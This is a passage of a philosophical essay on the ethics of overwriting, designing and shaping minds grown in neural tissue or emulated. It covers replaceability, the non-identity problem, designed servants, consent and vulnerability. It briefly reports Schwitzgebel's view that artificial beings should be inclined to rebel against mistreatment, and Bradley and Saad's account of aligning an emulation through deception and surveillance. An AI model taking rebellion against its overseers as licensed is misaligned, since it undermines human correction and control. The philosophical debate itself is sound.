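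McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, accepts the circle and denies that it is a fault. Alex's 30 years in Y are a pure gain compared with dying at birth. Compared with Z, Y means an early death, which deprives a grown man of 40 years that he has a strong interest in living. So the moral weight of a benefit depends on what we compare it with, and we should expect our preferences to change with the comparison. McMahan would choose Y if all three outcomes were available. His view explains why the circle arises, but it gives up a principle that most people rely on when they rank options. A laboratory deciding between the tissue and other patients might find that its choice depended on which options it was considering.

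McMahan also limits the account himself. Suppose a man will die tomorrow and would only have lain in bed until then. He has little future to lose, but killing him would still be seriously wrong because it would fail to respect him as an autonomous person. As DeGrazia describes the resulting view, time-relative interests govern the killing of beings with simpler minds, while equal respect governs the killing of persons and overrides any calculation about their futures. The figure of 1.45 therefore matters only if the tissue is not yet a person. If it had somehow become self-aware by month 12, the laboratory could not defend overwriting it by citing the low figure.

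These objections weaken the formula as a complete theory of killing more than they weaken its central idea. A being with almost no mental connection to its future plausibly still loses less by being killed than a ten-year-old does, even if something else also makes killing wrong.

### Whether the new person's life can make up for the loss

Overwriting replaces one possible life with another. If the tissue would have lived well for 80 years and the new person will too, total well-being is the same. The idea that a new life can make up for a lost one is called replaceability. People have most often applied it to farm animals, arguing that painless slaughter does no overall harm if an equally contented animal takes the dead one's place.

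It is easiest to accept if morality is only about how much well-being the world contains. It also gets some support from Parfit's No-Difference View, which holds that a bad effect matters equally whether or not it is worse for any particular individual. McMahan tests this view by comparing two ways of adding 20 years of life. You could save a 60-year-old stranger, who would then live to 80, or you could cause someone who will live to 80 to exist instead of a different person who would die at 60. Both would require the same considerable sacrifice from you. Most people think there is more reason to save the stranger, because he would be worse off if you didn't, whereas nobody would be worse off in the other case.

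Someone who denies replaceability can say the same about overwriting. If the laboratory leaves the tissue alone, there is nobody who has missed out on a life. If it goes ahead, the new person gains a life, but that gain doesn't compensate the earlier occupant. Even if the two are strictly the same individual, the connection between them is very weak. If we set it at 0.001 throughout, a number invented for illustration, 80 good years as the donor's replica would be worth only 0.08 to the tissue, compared with the 1.45 it lost.

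McMahan's account makes replacement less objectionable the earlier it happens. He holds that an individual who dies immediately after beginning to exist loses hardly more than one who never existed, so the reason to save it is no stronger than the reason to create someone else. This would apply to the tissue in month 3 if anyone was there. By month 12 there is a small loss that the new person's life does not cancel, though someone who accepts the discounting might think a great benefit to others could outweigh it.

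A being with a right to life would have stronger protection. Tooley points out that such a right does not depend on how valuable the life is. Even if the world would be better with fewer people in it, it would be wrong to kill some of them to improve it. Likewise, a happier replacement would not justify overwriting a self-aware occupant who wanted to go on living.

The replaceability argument also leaves out why the new person needs this particular tissue. If the laboratory could put the donor's organisation somewhere unoccupied, it could create the same life without taking anything from anyone. The new life can count in favour of overwriting only if there is no other way to produce it.

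### Pain during the overwriting

Pain is a separate matter, because a being can suffer without caring about its future. Tooley thinks a newborn kitten has a right not to be tortured but not a right to life. The kitten can want a sensation to stop without having any idea of itself, which it would need in order to want to go on existing. The same would be true of tissue that could feel pain but had no memories or plans.

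This pain counts in full despite the discounting, because the tissue feels it now, however weak its connection to a life 50 years away may be. If the overwriting took three months, and each month were as bad as a good year is good, the suffering would count as 3 on the earlier scale, about twice as much as the loss of the tissue's entire future.

McMahan considers a case very close to overwriting. Someone is going to erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while your brain stays conscious, and will torture your body immediately afterwards. McMahan thinks you would have reason to fear the torture even though none of your psychology would be left. Continuity of consciousness may give you little stake in the pleasures of someone with a different mind, but it seems to be enough to give you a stake in extreme pain in the immediate future. The tissue's occupant could therefore have a stake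 in a painful awakening even if it had almost none in the good decades that followed.

McMahan also suggests that whether a particular individual ends up worse off matters less with suffering than with benefits. There is a strong reason to prevent agony in someone who already exists, and it may be nearly as important to avoid creating someone who will suffer it. The laboratory would have to consider any pain the new person felt on waking, as well as what happened to the tissue beforehand.

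Koplin and Savulescu recommend anaesthetic for experiments on organoids that might feel pain. Anaesthetising the tissue during overwriting would be easiest if the laboratory could set the connections directly, since the tissue might not need to be active. It would be harder if the method relied on stimulation or training, which work through the tissue's own firing, because a drug that stopped the firing could also stop the overwriting. An effective anaesthetic would prevent the pain, but the occupant would still lose whatever future it had.

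## Whether a mind can be wronged by being designed in advance

Overwriting can destroy a mind that is already there, but building in and shaping need not. Suppose the laboratory in the grown-brain example builds in the donor's organisation. The person who wakes up is healthy and glad to be alive, but she resents having been chosen from a recording. She can't complain that the laboratory took anything from her, because she had nothing before it acted.

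### Why it is hard to find a victim

Derek Parfit made the non-identity problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), partly through the case of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. We might urge her, for the child's sake, to wait. But a baby conceived ten years later would come from a different egg and sperm, so it would be a different person. The child she has now gets a bad start in life, but he would not otherwise have existed.

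The same reasoning applies when a laboratory builds in a design:

1. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Without the design, the person who wakes up would never have existed.
3. Someone whose life is worth living is no worse off than if they had never existed.
4. The person who wakes up has a life worth living.
5. Therefore the design does not wrong that person.

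In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen asks who suffers if we make an artificial person who loves doing laundry instead of one who loves sculpture. The launderer did not exist before she had her desires, and the sculptor would have been someone else. Petersen admits that this reasoning has an awkward result in the story of Rumpelstiltskin, to whom the miller's daughter promises her firstborn. Without that promise, she would never have married the king or had that child. If the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than never exist, the promise seems to hurt nobody.

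But Rumpelstiltskin could free the child at any time after the birth. By then the child exists, so the child's alternative to captivity is freedom rather than never existing. Much of what seems wrong with creating someone for a bad purpose is how they are treated afterwards, and the non-identity problem does not justify that treatment.

The first premise is doubtful too. A stranger who lets himself in and sleeps on your sofa wrongs you even if he leaves you no worse off, and a victim need not exist at the time of the act. Someone who buries a bomb under a school, timed to explode in 20 years, violates the rights of children who are not yet born. So a laboratory could violate a designed person's claim before she exists, but it is harder to say what that claim would be. Unlike the children, who could have lived without the bomb, she could not have existed without the design. A right not to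 be designed would be strange, because everyone who could invoke it would owe their existence to its violation.

Shaping is different because the second premise may be false. Petersen considers a robot body that a programmer could turn into either a sculptor or a launderer. If the body is the person, then the launderer could have been a sculptor and may have lost out. But then dismantling the body before anyone programmed it would also harm a person, which he finds absurd. He leaves the biological version to his readers. In the grown-brain example, dismantling the brain in month 11 might well harm somebody if the tissue can already feel something, so it isn't absurd to think that the laboratory is shaping somebody who already exists. If that individual survives the shaping, she would have existed without it, and we can ask whether it made her worse off.

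Parfit's No-Difference View implies that a laboratory able to make only one of two people should make the one who will have the better life, even if making the other would leave nobody worse off. Petersen accepts that this may count against making the launderer instead of the sculptor. But it doesn't count against making both, since the launderer then adds a worthwhile life without replacing a better one. He argues that if it were wrong to add any life that fell short of the best, only people who could provide the very best lives should have children.

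### Authorship, open futures and knowing too much

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), objects to parents choosing their children's genes for reasons other than preventing serious disease. He thinks a person who learns that somebody designed her traits may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. A teenager can argue with her parents about how they raised her and reject what they tried to teach, but she has no similar way to contest the genes they chose. The relationship is also one-sided, since she can never choose her designer's nature in return. *The Ethics of Designing People* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) describes a style of argument that grew out of Habermas's objection, which holds that design compromises a person's autonomy and equality and turns them into a product.

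This objection does not require anyone to exist before the design, because the unequal relationship is between the designer and the person who later grows up. But it seems too strong when applied to choosing genes, since someone whose parents selected her for musical talent can refuse to play music. The objection has more force in the grown-brain example, where the laboratory installs convictions and memories as well as talents. To criticise the character she had been given, the new person would have to start from the donor's opinions about what makes a good character.

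Joel Feinberg's "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) is about children who already exist. A small child can't yet choose a career, a religion or a spouse, but adults hold those choices in trust for her and can violate her rights now by closing them off before she grows up. Sterilising a baby, for example, removes a choice the baby could not have made for many years.

Feinberg's right to an open future requires someone whose options are open when the act takes place, so it fits shaping a mind during development better than designing it in advance. If there is an occupant in month 8 who could still develop in several directions, steering her towards one of them closes the others. Before month 3, there is nobody with an open future for a built-in design to restrict. We could extend the right to people who don't exist yet, but the person who wakes up never had a different future for the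 design to close.

Hans Jonas, writing about human cloning in the 1970s, defended a right to ignorance. He imagined a clone of someone whose life is already well known. The clone and everyone around him know too much about him, or think they do. He can't find out what he is good at by trying things, because he already knows how the other man's life went. Jonas thought it hardly mattered whether genes determine how a life goes, since believing that they do would be enough to spoil the clone's freedom. Identical twins don't have this problem because neither has lived ahead of the other.

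Jonas's argument doesn't need an earlier being either, and it partly avoids the non-identity problem. Suppose the laboratory recorded the donor at 40, and he lived to 70. The new person could look up which of his friendships ended and what he died of. She would still exist if somebody hid this from her, so telling her might make her worse off in the ordinary sense. That reasoning doesn't cover the donor's first 40 years, which nobody could hide because she remembers them. She might also be grateful for some of the information, for example if the donor died of a treatable heart condition that her new body might develop too.

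### Minds made to want what their makers want

A mind copied from a donor at least has a character that grew out of someone's life. A builder could instead design a character for their own convenience. Philosophers have debated this mostly through the example of artificial servants who love to serve.

Petersen defends designing people who enjoy serving others. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make a person to almost any specification, out of flesh or metal. One button makes an ordinary baby from a couple's DNA, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. Another makes someone who dislikes tobacco and enjoys mathematics more than most people do. Later buttons make people who love helping others, and finally people whose greatest pleasure is clean laundry. Petersen challenges us to say which step is wrong and why.

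Petersen argues mainly by comparison with evolution. Natural selection might one day produce people born with a passion for helping others, and nobody would think them less free than we are. The hypothetical Person-o-Matic could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of such a person today. Petersen finds it hard to believe that the evolved person would be free and the duplicate would not, when they differ only in origin. He also points out that a Labrador's desire to fetch is its own, even though breeders designed it to have that desire.

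He accepts some limits. The launderers he imagines must be able to think about their desires and reject them, as a hunger striker can refuse food, and if they did, forcing them to keep working would be wrong. If the laundry ran out, we would owe them more laundry, even if we had to dirty clothes needlessly to provide it. He would not make a person who was bound to be miserable or who craved dangerous work. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is "ethically fishy", but he gives it little weight without an argument to support it.

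Bartlomiej Chomanski objects to the designers' attitude. As he summarises the objection in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023), making willing servants shows the vice of manipulativeness, because the designers are too ready to arrange another person's choices to suit themselves. This could be true even if the servant is free and happy, so the non-identity problem doesn't defeat it. But it doesn't obviously give the servant a complaint of her own. Similarly, a man who plots to cheat his neighbour but by luck leaves him richer has shown bad character, though the neighbour has little to complain about.

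Chomanski still opposes making it a crime, and his comparisons help to distinguish building values in from the other methods. In one, a professor wants a brilliant student to carry on his work, so he gives her slanted career advice until she wants only to be a philosopher. In another, he gets the same result by slipping a mind-control pill into her water. The pill is much worse, because it overrides a capacity for making decisions that she had developed without him. In a third, the student is a freshman with no idea what she wants, and over the years he instils the values that lead her to philosophy. Chomanski thinks programming a new mind is more like this last case than the pill, because a mind that does not exist yet has no values to override.

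That is a good reason to judge building something into a mind less harshly than overwriting what is already there. Shaping neural tissue could resemble either the freshman's case or the pill, depending on what has formed in the tissue by the time the laboratory starts. The freshman comparison also makes designers look better than it should, because she arrives with 18 years of her own experience, she can ask other people for advice, and the professor's influence stops when she leaves the room.

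### Self-respect and the chance to change one's mind

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, borrow a talking cow from Douglas Adams's comic science fiction that recommends its rump to diners and looks forward to being eaten. They suppose that the cow has a mind like ours. It is happy and apparently consents, but it values its life less than a stranger's meal. They blame its makers for giving it the intelligence of an equal without the ability to see itself as one. They propose that any artificial being that deserves the moral consideration we give humans should be designed with the ability to appreciate its own value.

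Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a less extreme case, a robot Jeeves whose only wish is to please Bertie Wooster. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves has to want the same impossible combination. If Wooster dies, Jeeves's whole set of desires collapses, whereas Wooster would get over losing Jeeves.

Schwitzgebel and Garza are less sure about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it a passion for diving into the Sun to collect scientific data. It sets off immediately and dies in ecstasy three days later. The mission has some value, so the probe need not lack self-respect. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and eventually chooses the same dive for the same reasons. The two could be identical at the end except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice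 is more fully its own, because it had a chance to discover that it wanted something else. They conclude that makers should give such beings time and experience to explore their values and perhaps change them.

Bales (2024) similarly argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In the draft book *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel (2026) goes further than the earlier policies and says that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should be able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them.

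Petersen could accept part of this, since he already requires that his launderers be able to reconsider. He would still reject the contrast between the probes, which depends on their different histories, because he thinks two people with the same mind are equally free however they came by it.

### Diana and the zygote

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), was written about free will in general, but it tests this disagreement well. In Mele's story the world is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. A goddess called Diana wants a certain deed to happen in 30 years' time. She works out exactly which zygote, placed in which woman, will grow into a man who does it, and she assembles that zygote atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up normally. At 30 he thinks the matter over sanely, acts on values he endorses and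 does the deed. The argument runs:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible when he acts.
2. In a deterministic world, nothing that matters to freedom separates Ernie's zygote from an ordinary one.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic world is free or morally responsible.

People who think freedom is compatible with determinism have to reject one of the premises. They could say that Ernie is free, in which case a predetermined character doesn't by itself undermine autonomy. Or they could say that Diana's intention makes him unfree. But if a bolt of lightning had accidentally assembled the same zygote in the same woman, Ernie would have lived the same life and had the same thoughts, and it is hard to see how he could have been any freer. If we accept both premises, Ernie is unfree, but only in the way that everyone in his world is.

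Design doesn't seem to affect freedom in a different kind of way from ordinary genes and upbringing, which nobody chooses either. But it may differ in whether anyone is to blame. If a landslide blocks your road, you are as stuck as if your neighbour had blocked it, but only the neighbour has wronged you. This is roughly what remains of Habermas's objection if we set aside his claims about freedom. Petersen's duplicate may be as free as the evolved person and still have someone who is answerable to her for how she is.

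The zygote argument gives less support to the grown-brain laboratory than it first seems to, because Diana designed a zygote and the laboratory would install an adult. Ernie had 30 years to try out values and drop some. Mele's earlier book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes Ann, a philosopher who has made herself extremely hard-working, and Beth, an easy-going colleague whom brainwashers turn into Ann's psychological twin overnight. Beth's new devotion to work does not seem to be her own, although it is identical to Ann's. Overwriting an occupant who already had values would put her successor in Beth's position. Building values in would not, because it displaces no earlier values, but it would still skip the years of growing up.

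The new person would remember those years. If she is the donor, she did the reflecting herself, but if she is someone new, she remembers reflection she never did and is more like Sun Probe than Second Probe. The laboratory could partly make up for this by giving her time, company and money of her own after she wakes, without expecting her to go on being the donor.

### Ten ways to mistreat an emulation

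In these thought experiments, the designer gets everything right at the first attempt. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think a real project would be much messier. They imagine Emma, a whole brain emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, with many of its settings starting at the average. At first her processing is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years, she is in something like a dream or a psychosis, and it takes about another million years of trial and error before she thinks coherently. The company then aligns her by testing and altering her goals until they suit human interests.

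The table lists the ten wrongs that Bradley and Saad find in this process. The last column addresses whether a company could avoid each wrong if it could build in a finished, working design before Emma first ran.

| Wrong | What happens to Emma | Would a finished design avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The company makes her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm | Only if it also had a better purpose |
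| Destruction | It deletes unwanted versions of her | Yes, during development |
| Suffering | It uses pain and fear to remove unwanted thoughts, and stages bereavements | Yes, during development |
| Deception | It tricks her into believing that she has escaped | Only if it never tested her |
| Brainwashing | It erases beliefs it dislikes | Yes, as there would be none to erase |
| Surveillance | It monitors her thoughts constantly | Only if it stopped watching |
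| Exploitation | It rents her out without fair pay | No |
| Confinement | It keeps her in secure virtual surroundings | No |
| Stunting | It limits abilities such as changing her own values | No, if the design included the limits |
| Disenfranchisement | She has no vote, property or say in the rules | No |

Perfect design would remove the wrongs that come from trial and error, but it would do little about those that come from owning someone. Bradley and Saad argue that design can't remove even the first kind, because nobody could write Emma's values into her from the start. Her makers have to cultivate them through long training, so they can't use the defence of the Person-o-Matic, whose people want to serve from their first moment. The same point applies to shaped tissue, because any method that corrects a mind until it matches a target has to act on the versions that don't match.

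The company could appeal to the non-identity problem, arguing that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not have existed without the training. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which having once won a colleague a large pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose. But the colleague would have existed without the pay rise, so the comparison doesn't settle the non-identity problem. Their better reply is that a good life for the final Emma can't compensate the earlier Emmas whom the company deleted, just as a thief can't make amends to his victim by giving a present to a stranger.

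Bradley and Saad think even a 1 per cent chance that Emma has interests like ours would leave the company with a lot to justify. They also apply the argument to advanced successors of today's language models, but they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

### What separates shaping from education

Parents and teachers shape children's minds without their consent, and a child whose mind no one shaped would be terribly neglected. If shaping a neural system is wrong but raising a child isn't, there must be a morally relevant difference between the two.

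One difference is whether the learner can undo the result. An adult can leave the religion of her childhood, though she may lose a good deal by leaving, because her education also gave her the means to question it. Habermas drew this contrast between upbringing and genes. It isn't absolute, since nobody can unlearn the way a first language formed their hearing, and a shaped mind might also change its opinions later. Shaping is most worrying when the target organisation includes an aversion to reconsidering, like the one Emma's makers give her.

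Education also responds to the learner. If a pupil hates the violin and keeps drawing horses, her teacher can encourage her to draw instead. Feinberg thought a child helps to make herself in this way, first by showing inclinations that her parents respond to and later by making more of the decisions, so she doesn't need a finished self before her upbringing begins. The closed loop that trained neurons to play Pong also responded to the culture, but only with feedback on whether it had hit the ball. The researchers had fixed the goal, and nothing the neurons did could have led to a different game.

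It also matters whom the shaping is meant to benefit. A mother who drills her son for six hours a day because she wanted to be a concert pianist herself is using him, even if he ends up playing beautifully. Mixed motives are normal. Parents who teach their children the family trade may also hope for help in the shop, and we usually accept this if they would put the child first when the two aims conflicted. The grown-brain laboratory shapes its tissue for the donor, or for whoever is paying, and would treat a mind in that tissue with inclinations of its own as an error to correct.

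None of these differences is decisive on its own, as the examples of the first language and the family trade show. But a method that was hard to reverse, ignored the learner and served someone else would have little in common with education. The laboratory could try to do better by watching the tissue for signs of preference and letting them guide its development. But an occupant with a real say in her own development might turn out to be someone other than the donor, so the laboratory could no longer promise anyone the donor's mind.

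## Who can consent, and to what

In the grown-brain example, the laboratory would have signed consent forms from the person who gave the cells and from the donor who agreed to have his brain recorded. Neither of them is the being in the tissue, which cannot sign anything. The laboratory can ask the person who wakes up for consent only after it has finished.

These agreements are separate, though they are easily mistaken for consent to the whole project. The cells might also come from someone other than the person whose brain the laboratory recorded, so we need to distinguish a cell donor from a mind donor.

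| Who agrees | What the agreement can authorise | What it cannot authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Cell donor | Taking the cells and using them in ways the donor understood | How people treat any being that develops from the cells |
| Mind donor | Recording his brain and using the recording | Displacing an occupant of the tissue |
| Guardian of the developing system | Measures that serve the system's own interests | Sacrificing the system for somebody else |
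| Finished mind | What happens to her from then on | What people did before she could agree |

### What cell donors agree to

Cell donors often give broad consent, which covers both the study they donate for and future studies that nobody has yet planned. Prabhune (2025) reports in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that scientists and ethicists debated this practice at Asilomar in California in November 2025. Nita Farahany, an expert on law and ethics at Duke University, argued against relying on it. Organoids can live for years, and researchers may find new uses for them. A laboratory might grow tissue to study one disease and then use it to study another, or an academic project might turn into a commercial product. Farahany wants continuing governance, with advisory panels that could include patients' families and disease advocacy groups.

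Such a panel could respond to uses that no form had listed. But it would supervise the laboratory rather than consent for the donor, whom its members have probably never met. Hank Greely, who helped organise the meeting, told Undark that controversial research needs more than a blanket consent. He doesn't see many donors complaining now but worries that many could.

In July 2026, researchers writing in *Nature* raised the same problem about biocomputers, which use brain organoids to process information. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) gives their example of someone who donates tissue for cancer research and never imagines it could end up in a computer. The researchers also cite the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave blood for diabetes research in the 1990s. Years later, the members learned that scientists had also used it to study ancestry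 and mental illness, and the dispute went to court.

The *Nature* commentary ranks three options, according to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*. Ideally, laboratories would make new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If that isn't possible, they should ask earlier donors for new consent. If neither is feasible, an independent ethics committee should decide whether laboratories may use the existing cells.

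New lines and renewed consent both require a donor's agreement, whereas committee review permits a use that the donor never agreed to. That may be reasonable when the donor is dead or untraceable, but not when the laboratory has found her and she has refused. Because tracing old donors costs money, laboratories have a reason to call it infeasible. Someone outside the laboratory should check how hard it tried to find them.

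Donors also need to know what an organoid is. John Evans, a social scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who has surveyed public opinion, said at Asilomar that many people think organoids stay connected to the person the cells came from. A donor who believes this might refuse because she fears the tissue will share her thoughts, or agree because she hopes it will. A consent form should therefore state plainly that the cells don't carry her memories.

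A cell donor, however well informed, can only give permission about her cells. Parliament passed Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 to improve consent after scandals over hospitals keeping organs, but according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural Organoids*, the Act similarly doesn't cover anything people make from human cells outside the body.

### What a mind donor can sign away

A mind donor can let a laboratory scan his brain, store the result and try to reproduce it. He can give up his own privacy, but his memories also contain other people's secrets. If his sister once told him about an affair, the laboratory doesn't have her permission to read about it just because he signed a consent form.

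What else a mind donor can authorise depends partly on whether the emulation is the same person as the donor. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, notes that if emulation preserved personal identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure, much as a patient makes arrangements before an operation. If the emulation is a new person, the donor is making arrangements for someone else, and may want things from the project that the new person doesn't. Whether an original's consent could bind a duplicate is a further question for the ethics of copying.

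On any view of identity, a person who wants to be copied into neural tissue can't consent for a subject who is already there, because only that subject can give up their claim to the tissue.

The two donors may also change their minds. Qazinform reports that some cell donors would like to be able to withdraw if they disagree with a later project. Before month 3, the laboratory could throw the tissue away. By month 12, the tissue may have become someone with moral status, and the laboratory wouldn't be entitled to kill that individual because a donor had regrets, just as a sperm donor can't withdraw consent after a child is born. If the laboratory promises in the consent form to destroy the tissue at any time, it may be promising something it will have no right to do.

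### Why the tissue cannot answer

To consent, the tissue would have to understand what the laboratory was proposing, be free to refuse and be able to communicate its answer. A "yes" signal from the tissue would not be enough to show consent. Engineers could assign one group of electrodes to "yes" and another to "no", much as the DishBrain researchers assigned areas of a chip to move a paddle. They could then train the tissue to fire at the "yes" electrodes, and it would do so without understanding that anyone had asked it a question.

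The problem is harder for a system that might understand a little. Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, describes a circular dilemma. Researchers can't find out whether a system is conscious without tests that may hurt it if it is. They should therefore ask for its consent first, but they won't know whether it can consent until they have tested it.

Doctors, relatives and courts make decisions for people who can't consent, such as babies and unconscious patients. They usually ask what would be best for the person, or what the person would have chosen. Philosophers sometimes ask instead what anybody in that position would agree to. All three approaches are hard to apply to engineered neural tissue.

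### Deciding on the tissue's behalf

A guardian who follows the best-interests standard chooses whatever is best for the person in her care. She may consent to surgery that hurts a child in order to cure him, but not to giving his heart to another child. If the tissue has an occupant with a worthwhile future, a guardian would have to refuse to let a donor's mind overwrite it, however much the donor would benefit. She could agree to some shaping, such as stimulation that the tissue needs to develop well, but she would have no reason to agree to making it into a particular adult.

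The answer changes if the laboratory intends to let the tissue die unless the overwriting goes ahead. Overwriting might then be no worse for the occupant than the alternative, and a guardian who saw death as the only alternative might consent. But letting the tissue die would be the laboratory's choice, so the guardian should also be able to ask for something else, such as a body and an upbringing for the occupant. She would struggle to do this if the laboratory employed her.

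For building in, the best-interests standard has nothing to work with, because before month 3 a guardian would have nobody to represent.

It can also be hard to decide who should speak for someone who can't. At Asilomar, Alison Singer, who co-founded the Autism Science Foundation and is guardian to two autistic adults, said that decisions about autism research largely leave out people with profound autism, because they can't speak for themselves and nobody counts their parents as having lived experience. People with profound autism make up 27 per cent of autistic people, depend on caregivers and have little or no speech. Their parents at least know what upsets them, while a guardian for the tissue would have only electrical recordings and a disputed theory of what those recordings mean.

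Substituted judgement means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If an unconscious man has told his family that he never wants a blood transfusion, they can follow his values even if they don't share them. The tissue has never had any values to follow. The laboratory might consult the mind donor instead, since the finished person will have his character, but he can only speak for the person who benefits from the overwriting, not for the one who might lose by it.

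Hypothetical consent means that the tissue would agree if it could understand the proposal. We rely on something like this when we pull an unconscious swimmer out of the sea, because nearly everyone wants to live. But tissue that understood the proposal would have a much more developed mind than it has now, and the answer depends on what we imagine that mind to be like. It would probably agree if it had the mind donor's memories, but an adult who grew out of the tissue's own early activity would probably refuse to be replaced.

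### Shiffrin's gold bricks

In a wrongful life suit, a child, usually one born with a disability, claims damages for burdens that result from having been created. Such suits have mostly failed. Joel Feinberg compared the parents or doctors to a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while saving her. The rescue benefits her far more than the broken arm harms her, so she has no claim for compensation.

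Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, rejects the comparison. The rescuer causes a small harm to prevent a larger one, while someone who creates a child isn't saving the child from anything. In Shiffrin's alternative case, Wealthy wants to give away some of his fortune and can only do it by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. One brick breaks Unlucky's arm. Unlucky keeps the brick, which he would not otherwise have received, but Shiffrin thinks he can still demand compensation for the arm.

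Shiffrin concludes that we may impose a lesser harm on someone without consent to spare them a greater one, but generally not just to give them a benefit. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, illustrate the difference with burns. You may burn a man's arm without asking if that is the only way to save his face from burning, but it is much less clear that you may do it to make him stunningly attractive.

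Shiffrin defines harms as conditions, such as pain or death, that put a person's circumstances at odds with their will. She doesn't require the person to be worse off than they would otherwise have been. An act can therefore harm someone who would not have existed without it, so the non-identity problem doesn't block her argument.

The MIT notes suggest a rival explanation, in which harms and benefits lie on one scale but harms weigh more. If harms count double and the broken arm is a harm of 10 (both numbers are invented), a brick worth more than 20 to Unlucky would justify dropping it on him without his consent. On Shiffrin's view, a more valuable brick would not by itself make up for the missing consent. The explanations therefore disagree about the case that matters to a laboratory, in which the benefit is a whole life.

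Another possibility is that the swimmer would obviously agree to a broken arm, while Unlucky might not want the gold on those terms. Shiffrin replies that the two cases would differ even if both people were equally likely to agree. She adds that people disagree more about which benefits are worth a harm than about which harms they want to avoid. If so, a creator is guessing, as Wealthy is. According to the notes, Wealthy also might kill someone, and the case is less clear without that risk.

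If Shiffrin is right, building in a mind requires consent that nobody can give. The person who wakes up gets a life, but she also gets somebody else's past and perhaps a body in a tank, and the laboratory hasn't saved her from anything worse. The principle might allow the laboratory to intervene in tissue that was already suffering in month 11, because doing so could avert a greater harm. But if the laboratory caused that suffering by growing the tissue without a body, it could not fairly claim credit for relieving it.

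### Would this make having children wrong?

Every child will be ill, grieve and eventually die, and no child agreed to any of it. Shiffrin accepts that her argument covers every child. She says burdens and risks come with "all procreation", so it would be arbitrary to hold parents liable only in unusual cases. She thinks this helps explain why parents owe their children support, which would be puzzling if the parents had done nothing that called for it. She doesn't expect many lawsuits, partly because many families already provide enough and people often don't demand everything their relatives owe them.

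Many people will reject the argument because they are more confident that having children is permissible than that Unlucky's case shows otherwise. Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, notes that some philosophers reject the principle behind the argument. *Imposing a Lifestyle* defends a different argument against having children and finds the appeal to missing consent unconvincing, because that appeal focuses on possible people who may never exist. One could also weaken the principle, so that a lack of consent counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

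The comparison with parents can't justify everything the laboratory does, though. Parents can't avoid the risk that their child will fall ill, but the laboratory could avoid giving its creation another person's memories or making her depend on one company for electricity. Someone who thinks ordinary parents do nothing wrong can still object to burdens the creators added for their own purposes. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (Steinbock and McClamrock, 1994) appeals to parental responsibility to explain why it can be wrong to have children in extremely bad conditions, so the objection needn't rest on consent.

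Shiffrin's idea of liability may be more useful here than a ban. A laboratory that made a person could owe her money, care and independence because it had imposed burdens on her without asking, even if no one had been careless.

### Vulnerability and the genie

Chomanski focuses on one burden, that an emulation would be at the mercy of whoever ran it. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which B is vulnerable to A if B needs something to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if more people can supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

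An emulation would score badly on all of these. Anyone with access to her hardware could delete her, alter her mind or copy her without her noticing. Small children are similarly dependent on others, but they grow out of it, while an emulation might have an adult's abilities and stay that dependent for her whole existence. Adults sometimes choose to trust others with their lives, for example when they board a plane, but nobody can ask an emulation for her consent before making her.

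Chomanski tests whether this makes it wrong to create her by imagining a genie who visits a man called Balthasar, whose world contains many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. The genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. If Balthasar refuses, the embryo loses this chance.

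In one version of the thought experiment, everyone always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept, because he will never abuse the device. In another version, people are cruel and enjoy one another's suffering, so accepting would plainly be wrong. The child consents in neither version, and the embryo and the device are the same in both, so whether Balthasar may accept depends on how people will use their power.

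Real people are somewhere in between, and Chomanski concludes that whether we may create emulations depends largely on whether institutions can give selfish people a reason to protect them. He doubts that licensing, inspectors or research ethics boards would provide that reason, since the same sort of imperfect people would run them. He prefers competition, in which an emulation who could earn money might pay a protection agency and switch to another if it served her badly, or choose to become a citizen of a country that wanted her taxes.

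The cases show that a lack of consent need not be decisive, but they are less convincing as evidence that only abuse matters. A woman who learned that a kind neighbour had always been able to kill her with a button might reasonably want the button gone, even if she was certain he would never press it. Good institutions could reduce this complaint for emulations by giving them control of their own hardware, as the philosopher Anders Sandberg has proposed.

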